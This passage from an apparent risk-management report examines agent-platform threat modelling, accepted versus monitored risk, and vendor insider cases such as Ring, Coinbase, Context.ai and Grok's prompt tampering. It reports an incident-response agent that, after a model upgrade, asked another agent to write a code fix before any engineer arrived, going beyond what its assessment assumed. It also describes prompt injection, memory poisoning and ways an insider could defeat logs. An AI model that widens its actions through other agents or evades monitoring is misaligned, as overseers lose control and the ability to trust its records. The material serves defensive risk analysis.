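|---|---|---|
| MATRA's table for attackers | Moderate | High (6) |
| Lower of the two inputs, as MATRA appears to do for accidents | Low | Moderate (3) |
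| NIST, chance of success rated Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| NIST, chance of success rated Very Low | Low | Low |
| NIST with likelihoods multiplied, chance of success rated Low | Low | Low |

The last row follows a correction proposed in the FAIR Institute's post *Fixing NIST 800-30*. The post points out that NIST's table can rate a successful attack as more likely than an attempt. For instance, a Moderate chance of an attempt and a Very High chance of success combine to High. The post instead multiplies the percentage ranges behind the ratings and takes the midpoint. For High (80–95%) and Low (5–20%), the product runs from 4% to 19%, and the midpoint of 11.5% is Low.

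The FAIR Institute promotes a rival method, but it is right that an event that requires two things to happen can't be more likely than either of them. NIST calls the result a score, but that doesn't solve the problem if people use the score to compare likelihoods. MATRA's combination table has the same flaw. The insider's minimum of 6 depends on that table, so it isn't evidence that vendor insiders are a high risk.

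MATRA also leaves out how often an insider would try. The analyst considers motive only when choosing the threat sources, and then scores capability alone. The score of 6 therefore applies to an engineer who has already decided to steal the records. NIST scores the chance of an attempt separately, using the attacker's capability, intent and targeting. If the firm judged the vendor's staff unlikely to try, NIST's tables would give a Moderate risk with weak controls and a Low risk with strong ones. NIST also lists the number of people with access, and how thoroughly their employer vets them, among the conditions that affect likelihood, whereas the MATRA score is the same however many engineers have privileged access.

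### Reducing a threat and removing it by design

None of these rules reduces the risk from an insider to zero, and MATRA's scale has no zero. Only changing the attack tree can bring that risk to zero.

A control reduces a threat when it lowers a rating of a vector that stays in the tree, or when it limits the harm the threat could cause. A design removes the threat from a given source when at least one required objective has no vector left for that source. The scenario then can't happen through that source, so there is nothing to rate. NIST gives the example of an organisation without a database management system, which has no exposure to SQL injection.

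Closing one route is usually not enough. The sandbox blocked curl, but the agent could still send the data by email or in an image address. Because the attacker needs to achieve every objective, the designer only has to block one, but that means closing every route to it. An approval step still leaves the vendor's engineer a route to the records. That route is gone if the vendor never holds readable records or a credential that opens them.

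The read-only database role shows how easy it is to claim too early that a threat is gone. Van hamme and colleagues write that the role eliminates the action objective "entirely", yet they rate the objective Low instead of deleting it. Low is the safer rating because the developer's workspace contains a file with credentials for the live database. If those credentials permit changes, an agent with shell access could use them to get around the role. A claim that a design removes a threat has to cover every route in the real system, including any missing from the threat model.

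### Limits of the method

The paper acknowledges that a tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the threat catalogues behind it. It also relies on expert judgement for likelihoods. Its scales are deliberately coarse, and it shows the rating at each node so that readers can find any rating they disagree with. This makes the method easier to check but doesn't make the ratings accurate, and coarse scales create their own errors. NIST warns that a risk on the border between two levels has to go into one of them, and that this choice can significantly change the order of priorities.

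The rule for combining routes can understate the risk, as the MATRA paper acknowledges. Suppose an objective has five independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, but MATRA would rate the objective as if it had only one such route. The paper therefore recommends considering the whole attack surface as well as the easiest path, but it gives no formula for doing so.

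The lowest-value rule can also overstate the likelihood of an attack. If an attack requires two independent objectives, each with a 50% chance of success, both succeed 25% of the time, but the rule gives 50%. The gap is smaller when success at one step makes the next more likely. For example, an agent that has accepted a hidden instruction may carry out the rest of the chain without further resistance.

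The paper tests the method on only one agent and leaves out privacy-specific threat modelling. That omission matters when assessing the risk from vendor insiders, who can harm a firm's customers just by reading the customers' records.

### Estimates based on data

Van hamme and colleagues suggest that attack tests and operating logs could improve the likelihood ratings. Many tests of prompt injection exist, but their results vary widely. The review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) collects reported success rates for prompt injection and for memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in an agent's stored memory. The rates range from about 24% for an agent built on GPT-4, an old model, to 98% in a different test. On NIST's scale, 24% would be Moderate and 98% Very High. The review attributes the spread to differences in the agents, the attack routes and whether defences were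 on, and it warns against combining the figures into one rate.

A success rate per attempt also needs a time frame before it can serve as a likelihood. On NIST's scale, the 3.77% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol would be Very Low. But if an attacker sends a hundred emails and each independently has that chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 98%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that resists one email will probably resist a near copy of it. Even so, the High rating for manipulating the agent is easier to defend for a year of emails than for a single email.

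Several recent methods replace some of the verbal ratings with numbers. *ATAG* (2025), which analyses multi-agent applications, multiplies each agent's impact by the measured success rate of attacks on it. It then multiplies the scores along a chain of attack steps, whereas MATRA would take the lowest score. This accounts for longer chains having more chances to fail, but the result is too low when success at one step makes the next step easier.

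Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, simulate how a failure spreads. Their model moves a system between states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic, and it measures the benefit of the controls as a ratio:

control effectiveness = probability of catastrophe without the controls ÷ probability of catastrophe with them

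Both probabilities cover a fixed period, which is 0.75 seconds in the paper's example of a warehouse robot. The controls in that example lower the probability from about 77% to 50.6%, a ratio of 1.527. A control that isn't on the path of the failure leaves the ratio at 1, which describes the sandbox in the case of the emailed records. The paper used 5,000 simulations, but the final scores use default parameter values and don't measure money or physical loss. The robot's score of 2,563,283 is useful only for comparison with other scores from the same model.

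*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) scores each action that an agent proposes. It keeps the likelihood of a threat, its impact, the active controls and the exposure left after those controls as separate quantities, because analysts often conflate them. The remaining exposure can be any value from 0 to 1, where 0 means the threat can no longer do harm. MATRA's scale has no such value. Someone still has to supply the numbers that go into the formula.

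For prompt injection, a firm can get some of those numbers by attacking its own agent, but it can't test how likely an engineer at the vendor is to misuse their access. To estimate that, it would need to know how many people have access, how often they use it and how often the vendor has caught someone misusing it, and the vendor holds all of this data.

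## What is the difference between a monitored risk and an accepted one?

An accepted risk is a residual risk that someone with authority has decided to bear without further treatment, for now or for good. A monitored risk is a residual risk that somebody watches for stated signals, with a response planned if they appear. Acceptance is a decision made on a particular day, whereas monitoring lasts only as long as someone keeps doing it. In the firm's made-up entry for the vendor insider, Tom Baker accepted the risk on 1 December 2026. A separate field describes the monitoring, and the firm revokes the database credential on any day when a lookup matches no incoming email.

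A risk can be accepted, monitored, both, or neither. Baker's signature accepts the risk but doesn't make anyone read the database log, and an analyst who reads the log every morning doesn't have the authority to commit the firm to bearing a loss.

### Four combinations on one agent platform

| | Somebody watches for signals | Nobody watches |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody has decided to bear the risk** | An engineer at the vendor could copy customer records with the stored database credential. The managing director has signed, and the firm compares lookups with incoming emails | An engineer at the vendor could read customers' emails on a screen. The managing director has signed for this too, but no signal would reach the firm |
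| **Nobody has decided** | A dashboard counts the emails that a filter flags as prompt injection. The count is rising, and nobody has settled how high is too high | A salesperson has connected a personal agent to the customer database and told no one |

Both examples in the top row come from the same entry. According to its residual-risk field, an engineer could read every email the agent processes, but its only signal covers database lookups, so the firm monitors just one of the two routes it has accepted. Labeling each route separately would be more accurate.

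Accepting a risk without monitoring it can be sensible when there is nothing to observe, or when monitoring would cost more than it could save. Monitoring a risk without deciding how to respond is more deceptive, because a dashboard that somebody updates every week looks like risk management. The firm still bears the risk, and the analyst has no instructions for what to do if the count on the dashboard doubles.

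The salesperson's hidden agent is the worst case. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), a guide by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warns that security teams encourage this when they refuse every request for an agent. The company then has no record of what the agent does and usually no way to switch it off.

### Where the standards disagree

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and a note to the definition adds that accepted risks "are subject to monitoring and review". ISO also notes that residual risk can include risks nobody has identified. Nobody can make an informed decision about those, so a signed acceptance never covers all residual risk. According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022 Main Changes and Implications*, the 2022 edition of the standard dropped acceptance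 as a separate stage of risk management and made it a decision point for residual risk.

NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011) treats acceptance as one possible response to a risk, and monitoring as a separate step that follows. Monitoring checks whether the chosen measures are in place and working, and whether anything has changed that could undermine the original assumptions. If a firm accepts a risk without adding measures, it only has to check for such changes.

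A risk can be large even when someone has signed to accept it. Under NIST's guidance, organisations ordinarily accept risks that fall within their own limits. For example, a company with data centres in the north-eastern United States might accept the risk of earthquakes because large ones are rare there. But NIST also allows organisations to accept much greater risks for a compelling reason, such as sharing very sensitive information with emergency workers to stop an imminent terrorist attack.

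Under the *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024), a risk can't be formally accepted and watched at once, although ISO expects every accepted risk to be monitored. "Accept" applies to the whole risk of an activity and means that no action is necessary for now. It has no tracking requirement and can't be combined with any other response. "Watch" applies to a particular cause of risk and requires named parameters, a schedule for checking them and sometimes a contingency plan.

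MITRE's *Systems Engineering* guidance also lists "accept" and "watch" as separate options. Accepting a risk means deciding, with the approval of the project's leaders, to make no special effort to control it. But MITRE asks for a plan under every option, and for monitoring to see whether the plan is effective. It isn't obvious what "effective" means when the decision is to do nothing, but perhaps someone should check whether the reasons for the decision still hold. The US Department of Defense's *Risk, Issue, and Opportunity Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2017) combines acceptance and monitoring under one heading, "Risk Acceptance (and Monitoring)".

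The same practice can therefore have different names. Here is how the firm might file the risk of an engineer copying its database, which it has decided to bear while it compares lookups with emails:

| Guidance | Likely label |
|---|---|
| ISO | Accepted, with monitoring and review |
| NIST | Accepted as a response, then monitored in the next step |
| NASA | Watch, with a contingency plan |
| MITRE | Accept or watch, with a monitored plan in either case |

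NASA's version of risk acceptance is the riskiest to copy for an AI agent. Dezfuli and colleagues require a team to document the assumptions behind an acceptance, and the team keeps looking for new risks throughout an activity. But nobody has to check those assumptions on a schedule, and an agent's behaviour can change while everything around it stays the same.

### Four questions to ask of a document

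Because the labels are unreliable, a reader has to look at what an entry commits people to do. Four questions help, the first and last about the acceptance and the middle two about the monitoring.

| Question | The firm's vendor-insider entry | The administrator entry in AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| What event would reopen the decision? | The agent gains write access; the vendor reports an incident or brings in a new support contractor | None named, though a Critical risk gets a monthly review |
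| Who gets the alert? | Not stated | Not stated |
| How fast can they act? | They revoke the credential the same day | Not stated |
| When does the acceptance expire? | 30 June 2027 | At the yearly re-approval |

The made-up entry names Ana Reyes as the risk's owner but doesn't record who receives the alert, and a head of customer service is unlikely to be reading database logs at night. The promise to revoke the credential the same day depends on the recipient. The AEGIS entry includes alerts for policy changes, but without a recipient or a deadline, they aren't enough to make the risk a monitored one.

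AEGIS does better with the risk that someone tampers with one of the cryptographic libraries it uses. It names the signals to follow, including security mailing lists and research on new attacks, and calls for a response plan if a library is compromised. It accepts the risk of unknown flaws in its own software only with continuous monitoring and the ability to respond to incidents. If the monitoring stops, the acceptance should lapse too, which a firm could easily miss if it documents the two separately.

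Speed should be considered separately because detection and repair can take very different amounts of time. AEGIS estimates that its monitoring would typically detect an attack through an unknown flaw within hours or days, while a patch typically takes two to four weeks. A team that can only wait for the patch gains little from the early warning, so it also needs something it can do at once, such as returning to an earlier version or disconnecting the system. MITRE similarly says that a fallback plan needs a decision date early enough to leave time to carry it out.

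An expiry date matters most when the reason for accepting a risk is temporary, because the arrangement could otherwise become permanent. In an example from NIST, an organisation accepts an unfiltered outside connection for a limited time during an emergency. It then cuts the connection, searches for signs of an intrusion and later installs proper controls.

### When watching reduces the harm

Monitoring reduces a loss directly when the harm continues until someone stops it. In that case:

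loss ≈ rate of harm × (time to detect + time to contain)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an engineer at the vendor has copied the firm's database credential. The database allows 300 lookups a day and the agent uses 200 of them, which leaves 100 for the engineer. Each lookup returns a different customer's record, and each exposed record costs the firm $20. Someone at the firm regularly compares the database log with incoming emails. Each check has a 50% chance of catching the theft, and revoking the credential then takes a day.

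If the checks are *T* days apart, and each has an independent chance *q* of noticing the theft, then:

average time to detect = *T* × (1/*q* − ½)

Suppose checks are *T* days apart and each has a probability *q* of catching the theft. The theft starts on average halfway between two checks, so the first check comes an average of *T*/2 days later. Catching the theft takes 1/*q* checks on average, and each check after the first adds *T* days. If *q* is 50%, the theft goes undetected for an average of 1.5*T* days.

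| Gap between checks | Average time to detect | Time including containment | Records exposed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 days | 2.5 days | 250 | $5,000 |
| 7 days | 10.5 days | 11.5 days | 1,150 | $23,000 |
| 91 days | 136.5 days | 137.5 days | 13,750 | $275,000 |

These averages are probably too low, because someone who misses a pattern once is likely to miss it again. Still, the table shows that a quarterly check is weak monitoring, even if it is often enough for reviewing the decision.

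This result depends on the daily limit on lookups, which slows the theft and gives the firm time to detect it. If the firm's database held 200,000 customers and had no limit, the engineer could copy all the records in one sitting, perhaps within minutes, and the loss would be $4 million whether the firm checked the log daily or quarterly.

For comparison, Clinton cites an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, attributing the figure to the Ponemon Institute's 2026 *Cost of Insider Risks* report. At 100 records a day, 67 days would expose 6,700 records and cost the firm $134,000. That estimate could be low because Clinton doesn't specify whether the 67 days begin with the first misuse or with its discovery. If they begin with discovery, the firm would have to add the time before anyone noticed. The average also can't include incidents that nobody found.

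Clinton uses the figure to argue that companies need to respond to agents much faster than to people. An agent that took one wrong action every minute would take 96,480 of them in 67 days, but only ten if someone stopped it after ten minutes. The argument is sound for repeated actions but works less well for a single action that nobody can undo.

Suppose a customer emails the firm about a medical condition, and an engineer at the vendor reads the message out of curiosity. The disclosure is complete once the engineer has read it, and an alert one second later can't undo it, so the harm can't be calculated as a rate multiplied by the time to detection. Monitoring can still deter the engineer beforehand, and afterwards the firm can use it to work out whom to inform and which access to close.

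Deterrence reduces the expected loss by making such a disclosure less likely. If the yearly chance fell from 2% to 1%, and a disclosure would cost $500,000, the expected loss would fall from $10,000 to $5,000 a year. These numbers are also invented, and the firm would struggle to find real ones. Deterrence depends on the engineer knowing about the log and believing that somebody reads it.

Many incidents cause both kinds of harm. If the email contains a password, quick detection comes too late to prevent the engineer from seeing it, but it lets the customer change the password in time to prevent later misuse.

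### Anthropic's incident-response agent

Clinton describes a risk that Anthropic accepted largely because it could closely watch the AI agent involved. When something goes wrong with a live service, engineers have to open a discussion channel, bring in the right people and document what happens, often in the middle of the night. Anthropic built an agent to do much of this. It could read production logs, post messages in Slack (the company's chat system) and draft a report after the incident. The logs contained no personal data.

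Anthropic asked four questions about the agent: what untrusted content it reads, what actions it can take, how large its blast radius is, and how well people can observe it. The security team found no untrusted content, because the agent read only Anthropic's own logs and internal messages. It could create new documents and messages but couldn't edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. The worst outcome the team could construct was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted channel. The company's central security log recorded every action, and Clinton expected anything unusual to surface there within minutes.

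The first of these findings may be too favorable. Clinton defines untrusted content as anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. Production logs often contain outside text, such as a web address that a visitor requested, and an attacker could hide an instruction in it. The finding holds only if Anthropic's logs exclude such text, which the absence of personal data doesn't guarantee.

In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. Soon afterwards, during an incident, the agent noticed that it had already found the cause of the fault in an error report. Before the on-call engineer arrived, the agent used Slack to ask another internal agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

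The new behaviour used only permissions the agent already had. The team had treated a Slack message as something for people to read, but another agent could also read it and act on it with much greater access. In OpenAI's terms, the reachable surface was larger than the assessment had assumed, and the older model had never used that extra part.

Clinton concludes that the controls worked, since the exchange took place in a channel people could see and the change still needed human approval. This seems right, though the log let Anthropic's staff reconstruct the agent's reasoning afterwards, while the review kept an unapproved change out of production. Clinton doesn't report how long it took anyone to notice the new behaviour, so the case doesn't show that unexpected actions are noticed within minutes.

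Clinton says the new worst case is a code change that contains a line from the production logs. That assumes the reviewer catches a bad fix, but an engineer who has just woken up to a failing service might approve one. Microsoft's toolkit lists this weakness among its own residual risks. Anthropic has nevertheless kept the behaviour, and its agents now regularly contact one another during incidents while people monitor them.

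### Why a new model should reopen the decision

Accepting a risk relies on assumptions about what the agent will do as well as what its permissions allow. A model upgrade can invalidate the assumptions about behavior without affecting those about permissions. Anthropic's experience would not have triggered any of the early reviews in the firm's entry, so the entry needs to add a change of model as a trigger.

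Suppose the firm also has a scheduling agent that reads the same drafts folder as the inbox agent. After an upgrade, the inbox agent might leave a request there and so gain the use of the company calendar, even though its own permissions haven't changed. The firm should therefore also reopen the decision when another agent joins a shared folder or channel, because the new agent changes what a message there can accomplish.

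In a platform-managed deployment, the vendor may choose the model, so the firm can act on this trigger only if the vendor announces changes in advance. Advance notice should therefore be a condition of the acceptance. A fixed review date is a poor substitute. Clinton argues that a risk register reviewed quarterly can't govern systems that change faster than the review process. An upgrade the day after a quarterly review could run for three months before anyone reconsidered it.

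Models change often, and a managing director who has to sign again each time will soon sign without reading. To avoid this, the risk owner can have someone run each new model on a set of old emails and compare its actions with the previous model's. The decision goes back to the managing director only if the agent does something of a new kind. As a further safeguard, the firm can follow Anthropic's usual practice of introducing an agent to a small group of users and watching the logs before giving more people access.

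A new model can also reduce a risk, for instance by resisting prompt injection better. The review might then lead the firm to relax a control.

### An insider who can edit the log

All of this assumes that the log is accurate. If an administrator at the vendor can misuse data and then delete the evidence, the time to detect has no upper limit, even though the firm still lists the risk as monitored.

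One defence is a hash chain, which AEGIS uses to check its audit records. Each log entry includes a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. But an administrator who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate every fingerprint. To detect this, the vendor could send the customer the latest fingerprint every hour. If someone then rewrote earlier entries, the recalculated fingerprint would not match the customer's copy.

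Write-once storage protects existing log entries, but an administrator might turn off logging before doing anything. AEGIS considers a disaster in which several defences fail together, including network monitoring, which is off for maintenance. As a partial remedy, the logging system can send a routine message every minute to a receiver that the administrator doesn't control, and the receiver can raise an alarm if the messages stop.

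Neither method detects an action that was never logged. An administrator who controls the logging software can make it omit one action and record everything else correctly. The fingerprints will still match, and the routine messages will still arrive on time. Only a separate system that observed the same action could expose the omission.

Clinton advises customers to have the vendor stream records of agent activity to the customer's own security system. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, can send details of every tool it uses, including whether the action succeeded and which user was involved. Once those records arrive, the vendor's staff can't delete the customer's copy. But the records cover only what the agent does, so they wouldn't include a vendor engineer opening stored emails directly.

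The firm can more easily detect the theft of database records, because it can keep its own database log and record of incoming email where the vendor's staff can't change them. An engineer who knew the rule could still avoid detection by looking up only customers who had written that day, or by sending an email in a customer's name to create a match.

The firm has no second record of emails read inside the vendor's systems. Unless someone outside the administrators' control keeps a reliable log of that access, the firm should list this part of the risk as accepted and unmonitored, and Tom Baker should see that wording before he signs again in June.

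## What can an insider at the vendor do, and what have insiders done?

The engineer in the firm's made-up entry can read emails and copy a database credential. Some other employees of the vendor and its suppliers have privileged access that lets them do more. An insider may be able to read what customers entrust to the agent, use credentials stored on the platform to act in customers' other systems, or change the agent itself. There are documented cases of each, but most come from ordinary online services, so they are better evidence of how people misuse such access than of how often it happens on agent platforms.

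### Who has privileged access

Vendors divide the work differently, but a typical platform-managed service needs most of these roles:

| Role | Why the role needs access | What it could reach in the inbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Repairs the live service at any hour | Prompts, the customer records in them, stored credentials |
| Support staff | Answer the firm's questions about its account | Past tasks, drafts and settings |
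| Release engineer | Publishes new versions of the harness | The code that handles every email |
| Safety reviewer | Reads material that a filter has flagged as possible abuse | The full text of flagged emails and drafts |
| Contractor | Does any of these jobs for another employer | The same as an employee in that job |
| Model provider's staff | Run and monitor the language model | The prompts that the harness sends, and the model itself |
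| Cloud host's staff | Maintain the underlying machines | Disks and memory, unless technical barriers prevent it |

AI companies disagree about whether the cloud host's staff count as insiders at all.

Support staff and reviewers look at customers' material as part of their job, but they are easy to overlook because they don't administer systems. Fortune (2025) mentions a 2019 Bloomberg report that Facebook paid contractors to transcribe users' audio chats, and that the contractors didn't know how the company had obtained the recordings.

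The number of people with access matters as much as their roles. If each of *n* people independently has a yearly chance *p* of misusing it, then:

chance of at least one misuse in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of misusing it, an invented figure. The chance that at least one of them does is about 5% with 50 people and about 39% with 500. Real cases aren't fully independent, since a gang that offers bribes will approach many employees at once.

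### Malice, curiosity, bribery and stolen accounts

An engineer with a grudge may want to do damage, a curious one may look up a former partner, and a support agent may take a bribe. Sometimes an outsider steals and uses the login of an employee who intends no harm.

In threat models, "insider" usually means someone with authorised access who knowingly misuses it, whether out of malice, out of curiosity or for a bribe. A stolen account usually counts as an outside attack. The distinction affects the choice of defences, because background checks and the fear of dismissal may restrain an employee but do nothing against a thief with the employee's password. Limiting what the account can open works against both. Customers suffer the same loss either way, so the vendor should also include stolen staff accounts in its threat model, even if they get a separate row.

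A case from April 2026 is harder to classify. A small group on Discord gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of its ability to find security flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's evaluation contractors. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group also guessed the model's location, using information that hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor.

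The login was valid, but most of the people who benefited from it had no right to use it. The Next Web reported that the group's Discord channel exists to gather information about unreleased models, so curiosity seems the most likely motive. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. The case involved a model and no customer data, so it is relevant to the inbox agent only in showing how far access can spread through a supplier.

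### Reading: prompts, files and memory

Each of the inbox agent's prompts combines a customer's email with that customer's database record. The platform may also hold attachments, such as a photograph of a passport. If the agent has a memory (notes it keeps between tasks), an engineer could learn from it which customers are ill or in debt without searching the mailbox.

The most detailed account of staff viewing customers' material is in a US Federal Trade Commission lawsuit against Ring, Amazon's home-camera company. *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that before September 2017, every Ring employee and hundreds of Ukraine-based contractors could open every customer's videos, whether or not they needed to. It also alleges that between June and August 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, often for an hour or more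 a day, and looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom".

Ring's systems did not flag the behaviour. A co-worker reported it to a supervisor, who at first replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor took the report seriously only after noticing which women the employee chose to watch. Monitoring staff is difficult partly because repair work can also involve opening many accounts, so a log of it may look much like a log of spying.

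Ring then restricted access in stages, but the misuse continued:

| Date | Alleged misuse | Ring's next change |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 2017 | An employee watches the recordings of at least 81 women | September 2017: support agents need the customer's consent |
| January 2018 | An employee finds a colleague's camera through her email address and watches her recordings | February 2018: engineers need a business reason |
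| February 2018 | A contractor builds an unauthorised route into Ring's services to try to reach customer videos | Ring removes that team's ability to build such routes |
| May 2018 | An employee tells a customer's ex-husband about her recordings | February 2019: most staff need the customer's consent |

The proposed settlement required Ring to pay $5.8 million and delete the data and algorithms it had derived from videos it reviewed unlawfully, according to EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for “Egregious Violations of Users’ Privacy”* (2023).

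Curious employees tend to look at people who interest them. Bribed employees copy as many records as they can, as happened at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to the company's report to US financial regulators, which Thrunt reproduces, criminals paid support workers outside the United States to collect data from systems the workers needed for their jobs.

Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) lists the data the insiders copied, which included names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents, but no passwords. The criminals wanted the data so they could pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency. The breach affected about 69,500 customers, according to *Former Coinbase Support Agent Arrested in India Over Insider Data Breach* (Apostol, 2025).

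Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom. Fortune (2025) reported an estimated cost of $180 million to $400 million, including refunds to customers, which works out at roughly $2,600 to $5,800 per affected person. The firm's invented figure of $20 per exposed record could therefore be far too low if criminals can use the records to steal from its customers.

Coinbase says in its *Notice of Data Breach* that its own monitoring detected the workers, whom it dismissed. But it notified affected customers only on 15 May 2025, four days after the ransom email arrived. White notes that Coinbase later admitted knowing of suspicious access as early as January. Until they were notified, customers had less reason to distrust a caller who had their account details. The firm should therefore ask its vendor how soon it reports suspected misuse, as well as how soon it detects it.

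Coinbase opened a new support centre in the United States and invested more in detecting insiders. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reported an arrest that December. Responsibility for the breach is still disputed. Customers sued TaskUs, an outsourcing company, for negligence, and TaskUs told Fortune (2025) that the claims had no merit. Fortune's source said that the hackers had targeted other outsourcing companies, sometimes successfully, so the risk extends to suppliers a customer may never have heard of.

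Technical checks may not stop an engineer who understands them. London police are investigating a former Meta engineer over the download of about 30,000 private Facebook images. The engineer allegedly wrote a script to get around Meta's internal security checks, Information Age reported. Meta found the suspected breach, dismissed the engineer and went to the police. It had known about the suspected breach for more than a year before the case became public, according to STV News' *Facebook worker faces criminal probe for ‘downloading 30,000 private pictures’*.

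### Acting: the credentials that the platform stores

An insider who copies one of the firm's stored credentials can use it without going through the agent. Because the firm's entry specifies a read-only database credential and an email credential that cannot send, an engineer could not use them to delete orders or write to customers directly.

But the email credential must also allow reading the inbox. An engineer could request a password reset at another service the firm uses and take the link from the firm's mail. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious thing an agent can do before someone else has to make a decision. That may be a saved draft for the inbox agent, but an engineer with the same credential could take control of another account.

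An insider can cause far more damage with a credential that can write or delete data. According to longform.social, a company that hosted data for US federal agencies dismissed two brothers on 18 February 2025 after discovering that one had a felony conviction. Within about five minutes it had cut off that brother's remote access, but the other brother still had his and later admitted deleting 96 databases. On an agent platform, closing both employees' accounts might not be enough, because a customer's credential that an employee has already copied keeps working until the customer revokes it.

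Rabbit, which makes a handheld AI assistant called the r1, found in 2024 that an employee had given internal code to a group of activist hackers (Rabbit, 2024). The code contained several API keys, strings that let a program use an outside service. The company learned of the leak on 25 June, when the group announced that it had the keys. To prove it, the group sent messages from Rabbit's administrative addresses to reporters at 404 Media.

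Rabbit said the only misuse it found was a set of defamatory emails to its staff, some journalists and members of the group. It dismissed the employee, replaced the keys and moved them out of the code into dedicated storage. It later maintained that its security systems had not failed. 404 Media rejected that argument because the keys should never have been in the code. The criticism is fair, since anyone who could read the code could also use the keys.

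One key gave access to the text of replies that Rabbit's r1 had spoken aloud. Rabbit said that no customer data was exposed, and it had removed the link between each reply and its user. But a reply that contained a home address or details of a medical appointment might still identify the user.

The most serious of these incidents at an agent company began with a stolen login. Context.ai offered a hosted service called AI Office Suite, whose agents could act in users' other applications. To allow this, it held OAuth tokens, which a service such as Google issues so that another program can use someone's account. The attack spread in stages:

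1. Around February 2026, by Trend Micro's estimate, malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* traces the malware to a cheat for the online game Roblox and adds that it exposed company credentials.
2. The attacker entered Context.ai's cloud systems and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some users.
3. One token belonged to an employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, who had connected a work Google account and granted the agent every permission it requested.
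4. The attacker took over that employee's Google account and used it to reach Vercel's internal systems.
5. There, the attacker decrypted settings that some of Vercel's own customers had stored.

Vercel (2026) warned that those settings could include database passwords and keys for other services. Only settings that customers had not marked "sensitive" were readable in this way. Vercel notified the affected customers, strengthened the default protection for stored settings and closed the incident on 16 October.

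No employee in this chain appears to have been disloyal, but the attacker used the access of staff at two companies to reach the second company's customers. Vercel was not a business customer of Context.ai, but one of Vercel's employees had signed up, much like the salesperson with a hidden agent in the previous section.

Context.ai had detected the intrusion in March, hired investigators and shut down the service. According to its *Security Update* (2026), it learned only in April, with Vercel's help, that the attacker had probably taken tokens. The shutdown could not protect the tokens because the attacker already had copies. The firm should therefore be ready to revoke its credentials as soon as the vendor reports any intrusion, without waiting to hear what the attacker took.

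Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations* describes how attackers in August 2025 used stolen tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product, to reach some Google Workspace accounts. The incident is evidence that stored tokens are valuable to any thief, including an insider.

### Changing: prompts, updates, logs and the model

An insider who can change the platform can do harm without opening any particular customer's data. Most platforms have a system prompt, a set of instructions that the harness gives the model before each task. An insider could edit this to make the inbox agent recommend a particular product or ask customers for information the firm doesn't need. A harness update could lift the restriction on database lookups, or copy every prompt to an outside server. Turning off the log would help hide either change.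 An insider might also replace the model with one that is easier to manipulate by prompt injection, which would leave the instructions unchanged.

The best-known example involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites its reply to a question about a baseball player's salary.

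xAI's statement, which VentureBeat published in full, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. The remarks stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain them and didn't name the person responsible. When users asked Grok, it blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's answer is not evidence of who edited its instructions.

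It was the second such incident in about three months. In February, a change to the prompt had made Grok ignore sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said at the time that an employee had made the change without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). After the May incident, xAI promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its prompts.

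Publishing the prompts lets outsiders examine the official instructions, but it doesn't prove that the live system uses the same text. Someone who can bypass the review could change only the live text.

Grok's remarks were also unusually easy to notice because they appeared in public and had nothing to do with the conversation. Only the firm's employees and customers see what the inbox agent writes. They might notice a strange sentence in a draft, but a harness update that copied prompts elsewhere would leave the drafts unchanged.

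### Why agents raise the stakes

With ordinary hosted software, an employee of the email host might read a firm's mail, and an employee of the database host might open its records. An agent platform's prompts combine material from the two systems, and its stored credentials may give access to both. A single insider at the platform could therefore do what would otherwise take an insider at each host.

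An insider could also change what an agent does for every customer by adding one sentence to a shared system prompt. Making conventional software do something new usually requires writing code, but an agent interprets plain-language instructions and already has tools for carrying them out.

It may also be hard to tell who acted, because an engineer who uses the agent's credential appears in the database log under the agent's name. OpenAI advises companies to keep records that link each action to a task and to the person who authorised it. Such records would supplement the firm's comparison of lookups with incoming emails.

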